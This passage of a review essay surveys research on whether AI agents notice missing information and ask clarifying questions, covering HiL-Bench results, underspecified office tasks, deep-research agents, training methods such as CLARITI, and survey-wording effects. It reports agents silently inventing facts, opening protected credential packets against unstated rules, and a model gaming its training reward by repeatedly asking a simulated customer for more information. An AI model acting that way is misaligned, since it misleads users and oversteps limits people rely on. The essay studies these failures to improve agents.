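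A model can also read the transcript after a human interview and look for requirements that nobody stated. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. Experts in the field thought that, on average, 75% of the requirements it inferred could usefully automate something or save time. The customer may not want everything the experts found useful, but an analyst could ask about it in the next interview.

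## Whether AI agents notice what is missing

Unlike an interviewer, whose job is to ask questions, an AI agent with a task to finish has to work out for itself that something is missing, and it can usually produce some result without asking anyone.

To test whether agents notice missing information, researchers remove some of the information from a task that agents can already do and give them a way to ask for it. If an agent succeeds with complete instructions but fails with the gap, it probably failed for lack of information, not ability. An agent that asks about the gap has noticed it, but one that doesn't ask may have either missed the gap or seen it and decided to guess. These tests therefore measure the first two steps together, noticing a gap and judging it worth a question.

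### Gaps planted in programming tasks

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with 1,131 planted gaps, three to five per task. Half of the tasks are repairs to large software projects, and half call for a database query that answers a question in plain English. One question refers to "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit, and another specifies patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. Missing information makes up 42% of the gaps, ambiguity 36% and contradiction 22%.

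The gaps had to be realistic and prevent a correct result unless the agent learned the missing information. That information could not appear anywhere in the agent's files, and the researchers rejected gaps that a developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They then tested each task on several models and kept it only if the models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

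The agent asks its questions through a software tool, and another language model stands in for the human. If a question targets one of the planted gaps, the agent receives the exact answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad gets no answer, and a question about several gaps gets an answer to only one, whereas most colleagues would answer such questions more fully.

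Agents can ask too little or too much, so the score combines two measures. *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent successfully asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that hit a gap. The score, called Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its F1 score is 14.5%.

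The table gives the results for four models from early 2026. "Solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when free to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.7 |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.6 |
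| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 1.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 2.7 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 4.7 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for the best results when free to ask, 38% on databases and 12% on software.)

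The fall in solved tasks makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because an agent has to settle every gap to solve a task. Suppose an agent has an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps. It will find all four in 13% of attempts, and its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 34%. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks, where it found most of the gaps. Recall is a better measure of noticing, and it shows that the two GPT models missed about three quarters of the gaps or more.

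The HiL-Bench results also can't show how often guessing fails in ordinary work, because the researchers removed every gap that a model could fill by guessing. The benchmark tests whether an agent notices a gap when its guess is almost certain to be wrong. Yang and colleagues' models had an easier task, since their guesses at unstated requirements were often right.

### Gaps that appear once work has begun

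Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and let it ask for clarification, but withheld the databases and their business notes. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Many of the gaps were visible only in the data. For example, a request for a school's "overall" rating seems clear until one sees that there are seven similar rating columns. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the question itself.

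The advice to collect all questions before starting is less useful to an agent that reads only the request, because it will have few questions to collect. It would do better to look through the files first, then ask its questions before changing anything.

An agent that can explore its environment may still miss gaps. In the software tasks, every model found fewer than 40% of the gaps, although all of them could explore the code. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common programming practice that they always have a plausible guess. The database tasks depend more on a particular business's private definitions, such as how many pupils make a school "overcrowded", so a missing definition is easier to notice.

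### Different ways of failing

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and found that the model families failed differently.

Acting on false beliefs accounted for 76–89% of the GPT models' reasoning errors on the database tasks. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` to represent "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the notes, no such column existed in the database. In another, it had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. A user who saw only the finished query would have trouble spotting these silent guesses. Being able to ask questions made little difference to these models because they rarely noticed that anything was missing.

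Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck more often than the other models did, and was the only one to say so. The researchers report that when it had no way to ask questions, it submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the 20 failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, also of 20 failures. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that recognising a problem and asking about it are separate skills.

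Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but only about a third of them were about missing information. On software tasks, it asked fewer than three. When it couldn't ask questions, it often stalled before running any query. Letting it ask reduced the stalling but led it to run more incorrect queries.

### Rewarding a model for good questions

To test whether a model could learn to do better, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for behaviour the trainers want. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated a question it had already settled. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

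With these numbers, a question is worth asking for its immediate reward alone if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. Including the final reward lowers that threshold to about 15% in a task with four gaps. A busy manager might prefer a higher threshold, which a trainer could set by raising the penalty.

In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of the same kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on databases and 17 on software, and both versions solved more tasks. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, though by less.

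Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to detect uncertainty they could not resolve alone. The transfer between the two kinds of task supports this, and precision rose along with recall, so the models weren't just asking more often. But every task had several gaps, so the experiment can't show whether the trained models would ask no questions when nothing was missing. In *Ambig-SWE* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested models on both complete and incomplete instructions for software repairs, and found that the models had trouble telling them apart.

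### Scores since April

The models in the table above are now far behind the best. In Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%. The figures are unlabeled, but they appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.4 has 9.7% in the ranking, close to the 9.3% average of its two results in the paper.

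Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in testing. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking but averaged about 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has also risen without explanation. The improvement is still large when measured from 38.3%. The leading models now solve about 80% of tasks when the instructions have gaps, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 averaged with complete instructions.

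This may not show a general ability to notice gaps. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so later models may have trained on them. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it cannot resolve. Such instructions can make a large difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools in May and found that forceful instructions to ask raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code.

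### When the agent can finish without the answer

In HiL-Bench, a gap always leads to a wrong result if nobody fills it, and the agent often runs into it while working. Huang and colleagues included gaps that an agent may never run into. They adapted 48 office and computing tasks, such as writing a sales report, scheduling a meeting and setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is vague or missing.

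The researchers tested five models: two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and what the model sees. Three runs of every combination came to 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. The researchers scored every version against the complete instructions. "Success" in the table means the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints.

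| Version | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Success | Asked a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
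| Constraint vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents asked for clarification most often when the goal was missing, which was also when they finished the task least often. But they didn't reliably ask even when they got stuck. For example, GLM-5.3 running in Codex had 112 runs with a missing goal in which it left the task unfinished without breaking a rule, and it asked for clarification in 55 of them.

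When the context was vague, agents tended to search. They used about 69% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than with complete instructions, and still succeeded much less often. An agent that compares several possible data sources may well have noticed that it doesn't know which to use, but it tries to settle this by itself.

With a constraint missing, agents finished as often as they did with the full instructions, but every run that finished broke a rule.

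Guesses also varied from run to run. When the goal was vague, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three tries on 39.7% of tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 10.8%. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. A user who gets a good result from a vague request may get a different one when repeating it.

The two OpenAI models succeeded most often when they had all the information, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average when some of it was vague or missing.

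### Rules that nobody told the agent

The zero in the last row is arguably unfair, because the agents lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen. The details of one task strengthen this objection. The agent had to find three times for a meeting and draft the invitation. The complete version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and says the packets contain protected credentials that the task doesn't need. The version with the missing constraint omits both the ban and the description, and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful".

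An agent that opens the packet when invited to is following its instructions. The guidelines for building these versions permit such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. The zero is therefore weak evidence of whether the agents were careless.

For the same meeting, the vague version still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but describes the validation packet as something used to complete the submission. This is a fairer test because an attentive agent could notice that the rule and the description might conflict, and ask whether it may open the packet. Across all 48 tasks, agents given a vague constraint followed the rules in fewer than half of the runs and asked a question in 5.8%.

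The objection is also about blame, and someone whose private records an agent has opened will care about the harm too. A manager who forgets to mention a rule needs to know that the agent will probably neither follow it nor ask about it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench to measure this kind of harm when agents run software systems. They vary how clearly an instruction states its aim, its target and how far the agent may go, and check whether the agent acts on the wrong target or exceeds its limits.

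### What the questions might have recovered

Nobody answered the questions that agents asked in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is then

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of runs with a question} \times \text{average improvement in those runs}.$$

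When a constraint was missing, agents asked a question in 4.9% of runs. Replacing those runs with runs on the complete version of the task raised their success rate from zero to 64.8%, a gain of about 3.2 percentage points across all missing-constraint runs (0.049 × 64.8). When a goal was missing, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs, and the gain was about 24 points. Answers would have helped a lot in both cases, but agents seldom asked when a constraint was missing.

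The estimate is generous in some ways. It assumes that any question recovers all the missing information, so an agent that asked only how long the meeting should be would also learn that it mustn't open the validation packet. It also doesn't count violations that happened before the agent asked, which an answer couldn't undo.

However, agents might ask more often when someone is there to reply. How often they asked also depended heavily on the harness. On the incomplete versions, DeepSeek's larger model asked a question in 47.3% of runs in one harness and 3.0% in another. The 4.9% is an average over 20 systems, so a different selection could have given a noticeably different figure.

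Agents don't need to ask about every gap, either, since some missing details turn out to make no difference. In LHAW, their test of long tasks, Pu and colleagues ran agents with details missing and sorted the gaps by how much the results suffered.

### Asking, assuming and not noticing

The tests so far count any run without a question as silent, even if the agent told the user what it had assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts stated assumptions separately for deep-research agents, which search for documents and write long answers with citations.

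To make their incomplete questions realistic, Wen and colleagues first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded questions after getting a disappointing answer. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a period or a group of patients, but also technical terms or what they wanted the answer to include. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing test sets and gave the incomplete questions to three agents, without hinting that anything might be missing. The table shows what the agents did when all these details were removed, with each range covering the three test sets.

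| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and answered | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked in more than 10% of cases.

The answers met between a quarter and two thirds less of what the original question required, but their citations were about as accurate as before. This makes the failure hard for a reader to detect. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, with proper references, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who had forgotten to mention the operation could at least notice that the answer discussed the lungs. Someone who needed to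 know about a treatment's use in children, but asked only about the treatment in general, might not notice anything wrong.

The last column probably overstates the agents' failure to notice. "What are the advantages of this drug for bleeding?" is a complete question, and an agent cannot know from it that the user meant one particular operation. DR Tulu's public version also can't hold a conversation, which may help explain why it almost never asked.

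Stating an assumption didn't lead to better answers. In three of four comparisons, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than those where the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is very unclear, and that they would answer such questions worst anyway. Users in this experiment also couldn't correct the assumptions.

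### Which gaps stop an agent

Both large tests included GLM-5.3. It scored 58.3% in the HiL-Bench ranking, so it must often have asked about every gap in a task. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it asked a question in 41% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4% when a constraint was missing. The two tests used different instructions and harnesses, but Huang and colleagues used the same ones for both kinds of gap.

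The most likely explanation is that an agent notices a gap when its next step requires something it doesn't have. It can't count "quick" pit stops without a number that defines "quick", and it can't produce a file if nobody has said what should be in it. Even then, it may invent the missing piece, as GPT-5.4 did with the nonexistent column, and is more likely to when a plausible default is available. A missing constraint doesn't block any step, so the agent can open the packet or delete the record, and the software reports that the action worked.

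The legal hold on the customer list is a constraint of this kind. HiL-Bench would probably have left it out, because its rules exclude requirements that no reasonable engineer would think of. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on HiL-Bench and still delete records under legal hold.

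## Building and training models to ask

Developers train chat models partly by having raters compare possible replies, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a finished answer with a clarifying question that hasn't yet led to one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this leads raters to favour the answer even when it presumes too much, though they didn't study any raters to check.

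Some evidence suggests that models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write the next message in real conversations in place of the human. English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. People giving emotional support did so in 3.1% of theirs, and GPT-3.5 never did.

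Preference training is less clearly to blame. In one small model, requests for clarification went from 0.5% of messages before preference training to 0.9% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model's agreement with people about when to ask or acknowledge something fell as training went on (a correlation of −0.79). So preference training may harm a model's judgment of when to ask more than its rate of asking.

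Pass-or-fail scoring also encourages agents to guess instead of asking. An agent that correctly guesses which customer record to keep scores the same as one that checked. If nobody is there to answer, asking and waiting scores nothing, while a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 on average. Trinh and colleagues, who built HiL-Bench, complain that research on agents rewards solving problems alone.

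### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to judge a reply by how the conversation would turn out. They used real Google searches, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant, and trained three small models as follows:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions about a search.
2. For each correct answer, another model plays a user who wants that answer and replies to the question.
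3. A model answers the search in light of each reply.
4. The question's score is the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted, and training favours the higher-scoring questions.

Judging questions by their outcome raised the F1 score by 4.4 to 5.6 points compared with ranking them using a model built from ordinary preferences about single replies. F1 here measures how well the answers matched the wanted ones.

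The models in that comparison always asked a question, so the gain came from better questions rather than better decisions about when to ask. A version that could choose whether to ask matched human judgments of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Some of the benefit of asking probably came from hints in the simulated user's replies. On searches with only one correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify, one model scored 25 when it answered directly and 38 when it asked first. The simulated user had access to the right answer, and its replies could contain clues even though the researchers threw out any that stated the answer.

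*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had applied a similar idea to everyday requests for advice. GPT-4 read the profile of an invented person and wrote an ideal reply to that person's request. A small model that hadn't seen the profile then held ten short conversations with another model playing the person. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal reply most probable, retrained the small model on it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72% of tasks. The figure fell to 65% and 62% when different models played the person. A version trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions instead.

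### Which missing information matters

Later work looked more closely at what makes a question worth rewarding. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) started from 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-5 rewrote each report three times, leaving out different kinds of information. A coding agent then tried to fix the problems from 700 of the rewritten reports and succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

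To see which information mattered most, the researchers built a statistical model that predicts success from which kinds of information are present. They calculated each kind's Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that kind is added, across every order in which the kinds could be added. Information about the error, such as the error message, had the largest effect (0.183), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.098). The expected behaviour ranked only fifth of the six kinds (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

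The researchers also argue that people most often leave out information that matters less. According to the paper's text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of badly incomplete reports and error information from 33%, but its table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out the most useful information.

A question about useful information still fails if the person can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the original report but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the person could see or do ("Which Python version?"). Unanswerable ones required a judgment ("What is the optimal version?") or knowledge of the program's inner workings. This test is rough because a real user might know more or less than the report contains.

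Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for the coding agent. Running the agent to test every candidate question would have taken too long, so they rewarded four properties equally:

- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The questions differ from each other and from questions about other reports.
- The full report contains the answer.
- The answer is a kind of information that affects success.

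A set of questions receives no reward if it falls short on any one property. During training, another model checks the questions against the full report, but nobody answers them. In the final test, on 250 reports, GPT-5 played the user and answered the questions from the full report.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
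| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI before the reward training | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the reward for useful information | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three reports, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. The researchers say it reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full reports, but that figure includes many problems the agent could already fix without asking. Missing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those, or three quarters.

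The reward for answerable questions appears to matter most, though it is unclear why. Removing it lowered success by 12 points, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop. CLARITI was worse than GPT-5 at finding gaps visible only to someone who understands the code.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

An agent can also get better at asking without any new training. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster split the work between two components. One component's only job is to read the record of the work so far and look for missing information, while the other edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement completed 69.4% of software repair tasks that had incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

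*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, reports that the agent succeeded on 54.8% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had complete instructions. The two-part version closed most of that gap. It asked in 68.8% of tasks, with about three questions in each. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the two-part version asked 85% in the early and middle stages. Asking earlier probably helped, since Gulati and colleagues found that early answers are usually more useful.

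The article also concludes that the agent correctly recognised when it didn't need to ask, because on the tasks where it asked nothing, it did about as well as an agent that couldn't ask (76.9% against 77.6%). But the scores should be similar even if the agent needed to ask, since neither agent got any extra information on those tasks. A better test would be whether complete instructions would have helped on those tasks, which the article doesn't report.

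The remaining tasks, where the two-part agent did ask, provide better evidence. Working out the results for these tasks shows that success rose from about 44% to 66%. The agent was therefore silent mostly on tasks it could do anyway, and asked where it needed help. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also reached 69.4%, but it asked in 87% of tasks, with nearly nine questions in each.

*Curiosity by Design* (2025) had already separated the two jobs, describing a coding assistant in which one model flags unclear requests and another writes the questions. Separating them doesn't guarantee that the agent will notice a gap, however. *CONTRA* (2026) compares Edwards and Schuster's method with a rival that collects many possible questions and then screens them. It reports that methods like theirs, which let the model decide whether to ask, often miss necessary questions. The rival did better with all four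 models tested, though its own developers ran the comparison.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Deng and colleagues, whose small gain from training on information gain came up earlier, worked with agents that serve customers of a shop or an airline. A separate small model watches the agent and can put a question to the customer after each action. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big],$$

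where $G$ is a written statement of what the customer really wants, $L$ is its length in tokens, $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the answer. The model earns points if the answer makes the customer's true goal easier to predict, and loses them if it makes the goal harder to predict. Staying silent earns zero.

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange some sneakers. Asking the customer to confirm the size and colour they had already given earned −0.05. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply included a gift card number. The example also shows a weakness of the formula, which gives every token of the goal equal weight. A long card number can therefore count for more than a short word like "not", even if getting "not" wrong would have worse consequences.

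A model may also be unsure of the goal because it is confused, not because the customer left something out. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues try to separate these two kinds of uncertainty, since the customer can resolve only the kind caused by missing information.

During training, another model played the customer. At first, this simulated customer revealed the next part of the goal each time it was asked whether there was any additional information, so the model being trained learned to repeat that question. Deng and colleagues switched to a stricter simulated customer that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

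This stopped the exploit, but it also discourages open-ended questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?" Human interviewers use such questions to find needs they haven't thought of, and a manager who knew about a legal hold might mention it in reply. CLARITI's penalty for questions that would fit any report discourages them too. Both methods teach a model to ask about gaps it can identify, but steer it away from questions that might reveal others.

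Deng and colleagues trained their model only on shop tasks, then tested it with five different agents.

| | Shop tasks (115) | Airline tasks (50) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Larger model without this training | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The average gain of 3.7 points gives the two kinds of task equal weight, and it falls to about 2.6 points if every task is weighted equally. The larger gain on airline tasks is encouraging because the model was not trained on them, but it amounts to fewer than three extra successes per agent.

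Because the model steps in only after an action, its question can come too late. In one case, the agent had already upgraded a passenger's seat when the model asked whether the $600 limit was for the upgrade or the whole trip.

This kind of reward may also teach a model to ask too rarely. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a reward for information gain produced useful questions but few of them. Adding a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests fixed this, but someone has to label those requests first, so the model learns to notice the kinds of ambiguity that the labellers noticed.

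### Gaps made by deletion

These gains may not carry over to real requests, because the gaps in the training examples are artificial. To train CLARITI, the researchers had a language model remove information from real reports, then turned the missing information into questions. CLARITI could have learned what a good report usually contains, which would help with real reports. But it could also have learned to spot traces of the editing, such as an oddly vague sentence where an error message used to be, and that wouldn't help with reports that haven't been edited this way.

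*ClarEval* (2026) put artificial gaps into 750 programming problems and found that the results looked natural to people. According to a blog article, raters scored them 4.12 for naturalness, against 4.25 for real questions from a programmers' forum, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But a model may pick up on patterns that raters don't notice, and natural wording doesn't show that the right things are missing.

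A deeper problem is that deletion can only remove what somebody wrote down. If the original report contains an error message, its author had the message and thought it worth including. Real gaps often concern things the person didn't know or didn't think to mention. The manager's request never included the legal hold, so nobody could make a training example by deleting it.

The best evidence against the worry is that training on one kind of task sometimes helps with another. Besides the airline result, Elfeki and colleagues found that training on HiL-Bench's database tasks helped with its software tasks, and vice versa. CLARITI's test reports came from different projects than its training reports and were shortened by a different model, so CLARITI can't have relied on one model's editing habits.

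*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports more mixed results for a model trained to ask questions and tested on shop and airline tasks it hadn't seen. On 21 of the 25 shop tasks, its questions more often led to a record that the task required, and on the other four they did so no less often. The airline results were inconclusive, and about half of the model's questions there nearly repeated an earlier one.

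These tests all change the subject of the task, but in each one someone has a complete version of the task and withholds part of it. A model that had learned only to detect withheld information could pass them all.

A decisive experiment would compare a trained model with the same model before training, told only to ask when unsure. Both would receive incomplete requests that people had sent for their own purposes, and those people would be available to answer questions. Both would also receive requests from which similar information had been deliberately deleted, and complete requests that a language model had reworded. If training helped only on the requests with deletions, the model would have learned to spot deletions. If training also made the model question the complete requests, the model would be reacting to the rewording.

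Some suitable requests already exist. Vijayvargiya and colleagues drew their list of missing information from 112 real reports that experts had judged badly incomplete, but they tested CLARITI only on reports that GPT-5 had shortened. The original reporters may be hard to reach, but developers who know the software could answer in their place.

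## Whether the answer supplies the requirement

Most of the experiments on AI agents so far replaced the person with something close to an oracle. When an agent asked a question in Gulati and colleagues' tests, the simulated user handed back the exact text that the researchers had removed. A real manager might fail to supply the requirement for any of four reasons:

- The manager doesn't know it. The legal department never mentioned the hold.
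- The manager knows it but can't put it into words. They can tell at a glance whether two records belong to one customer, but can't state the rule.
- The manager knows it but doesn't see that it matters, like the art historian who didn't mention that his archive was on paper.
- The question shapes the answer. The manager says yes to "Keep the latest?" but would also have said yes to "Keep the earliest?"

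These aren't the random slips that the information-gain formula allows for, because asking the same question again would probably bring the same answer.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets looked like this:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
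| Safe bet | 12 chips, with probability 11/12 | 24 chips, with probability 1/12 |
| Long shot | 79 chips, with probability 2/12 | 5 chips, with probability 10/12 |

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. They later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

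This inconsistency can be expensive. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. They will buy the long shot for 12, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 8. They have lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Some participants kept to their answers even though those answers made such a cycle possible.

Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments, so David Grether and Charles Plott repeated them with controls for 13 possible objections. The preference reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. Someone answering a clarifying question usually answers once and gets no feedback until the work is done.

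The likely cause is that asking for an amount of money draws attention to the amounts that people could win. When researchers replaced the cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

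Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering instead of looking up one they already have. If so, no oracle could always report the intended behaviour, because sometimes the person has not yet formed an intention. This applies to some requirements more than others. Whether the records are under a legal hold doesn't depend on how the assistant asks. But the manager may never have thought about how to weigh a complete history against a short list, so the form of the question could decide the answer.

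### Small changes in wording

Survey researchers have measured how asking the same question in opposite words affects the answers. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* compares the results with those of later surveys. The table shows the share of people who took the restrictive side.

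| Americans' views on | Would "not allow" | Would "forbid" |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (published 1941) | 75% | 54% |
| Marriages between black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% |

The last row shows that the gap can vanish. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, says double-digit differences are the exception. The pattern is well established for these two verbs, though. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) pooled the research since 1940 and found a fairly large average effect that varied greatly from question to question.

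One explanation is that people who don't care either way say no both to allowing something and to forbidding it. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* describes four experiments with 1,008 German adults that support this explanation. An indifferent manager might therefore say no to "Should the program be allowed to delete the older records?" and also to "Should it be forbidden to delete them?" An assistant that asks only one of these questions will record a firm requirement that the manager doesn't have.

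Offering a list of answers has a bigger effect. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when they answered without a list. The psychology textbook page *Other problems with polls* describes another survey, in which 61.5% of people picked "to think for themselves" from a list of the most important things for children to learn, while 4.6% mentioned it without a list.

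These figures can't show which answers were closer to what people really thought. A list may remind people of something they care about, or it may put an idea into their heads. But a list clearly discourages answers that aren't on it. In the Pew survey, 43% of people who answered freely named an issue outside the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the list. Similarly, a coding agent that offers its user three approaches will probably get a quick answer, and will seldom hear about a fourth approach.

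### People who have the fact and don't pass it on

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares real and simulated answerers. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, has a few facts that are missing from the records, for instance that one van must be back by 10:00.

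Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. They had the missing facts in written notes, and the software checked each of the agent's plans for them. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies only rejected it or gave a hint, without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the same role, not adjusted to behave like a person, left the fact out of 7% of such replies. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging about 24 characters against the model's 35, not counting spaces and punctuation.

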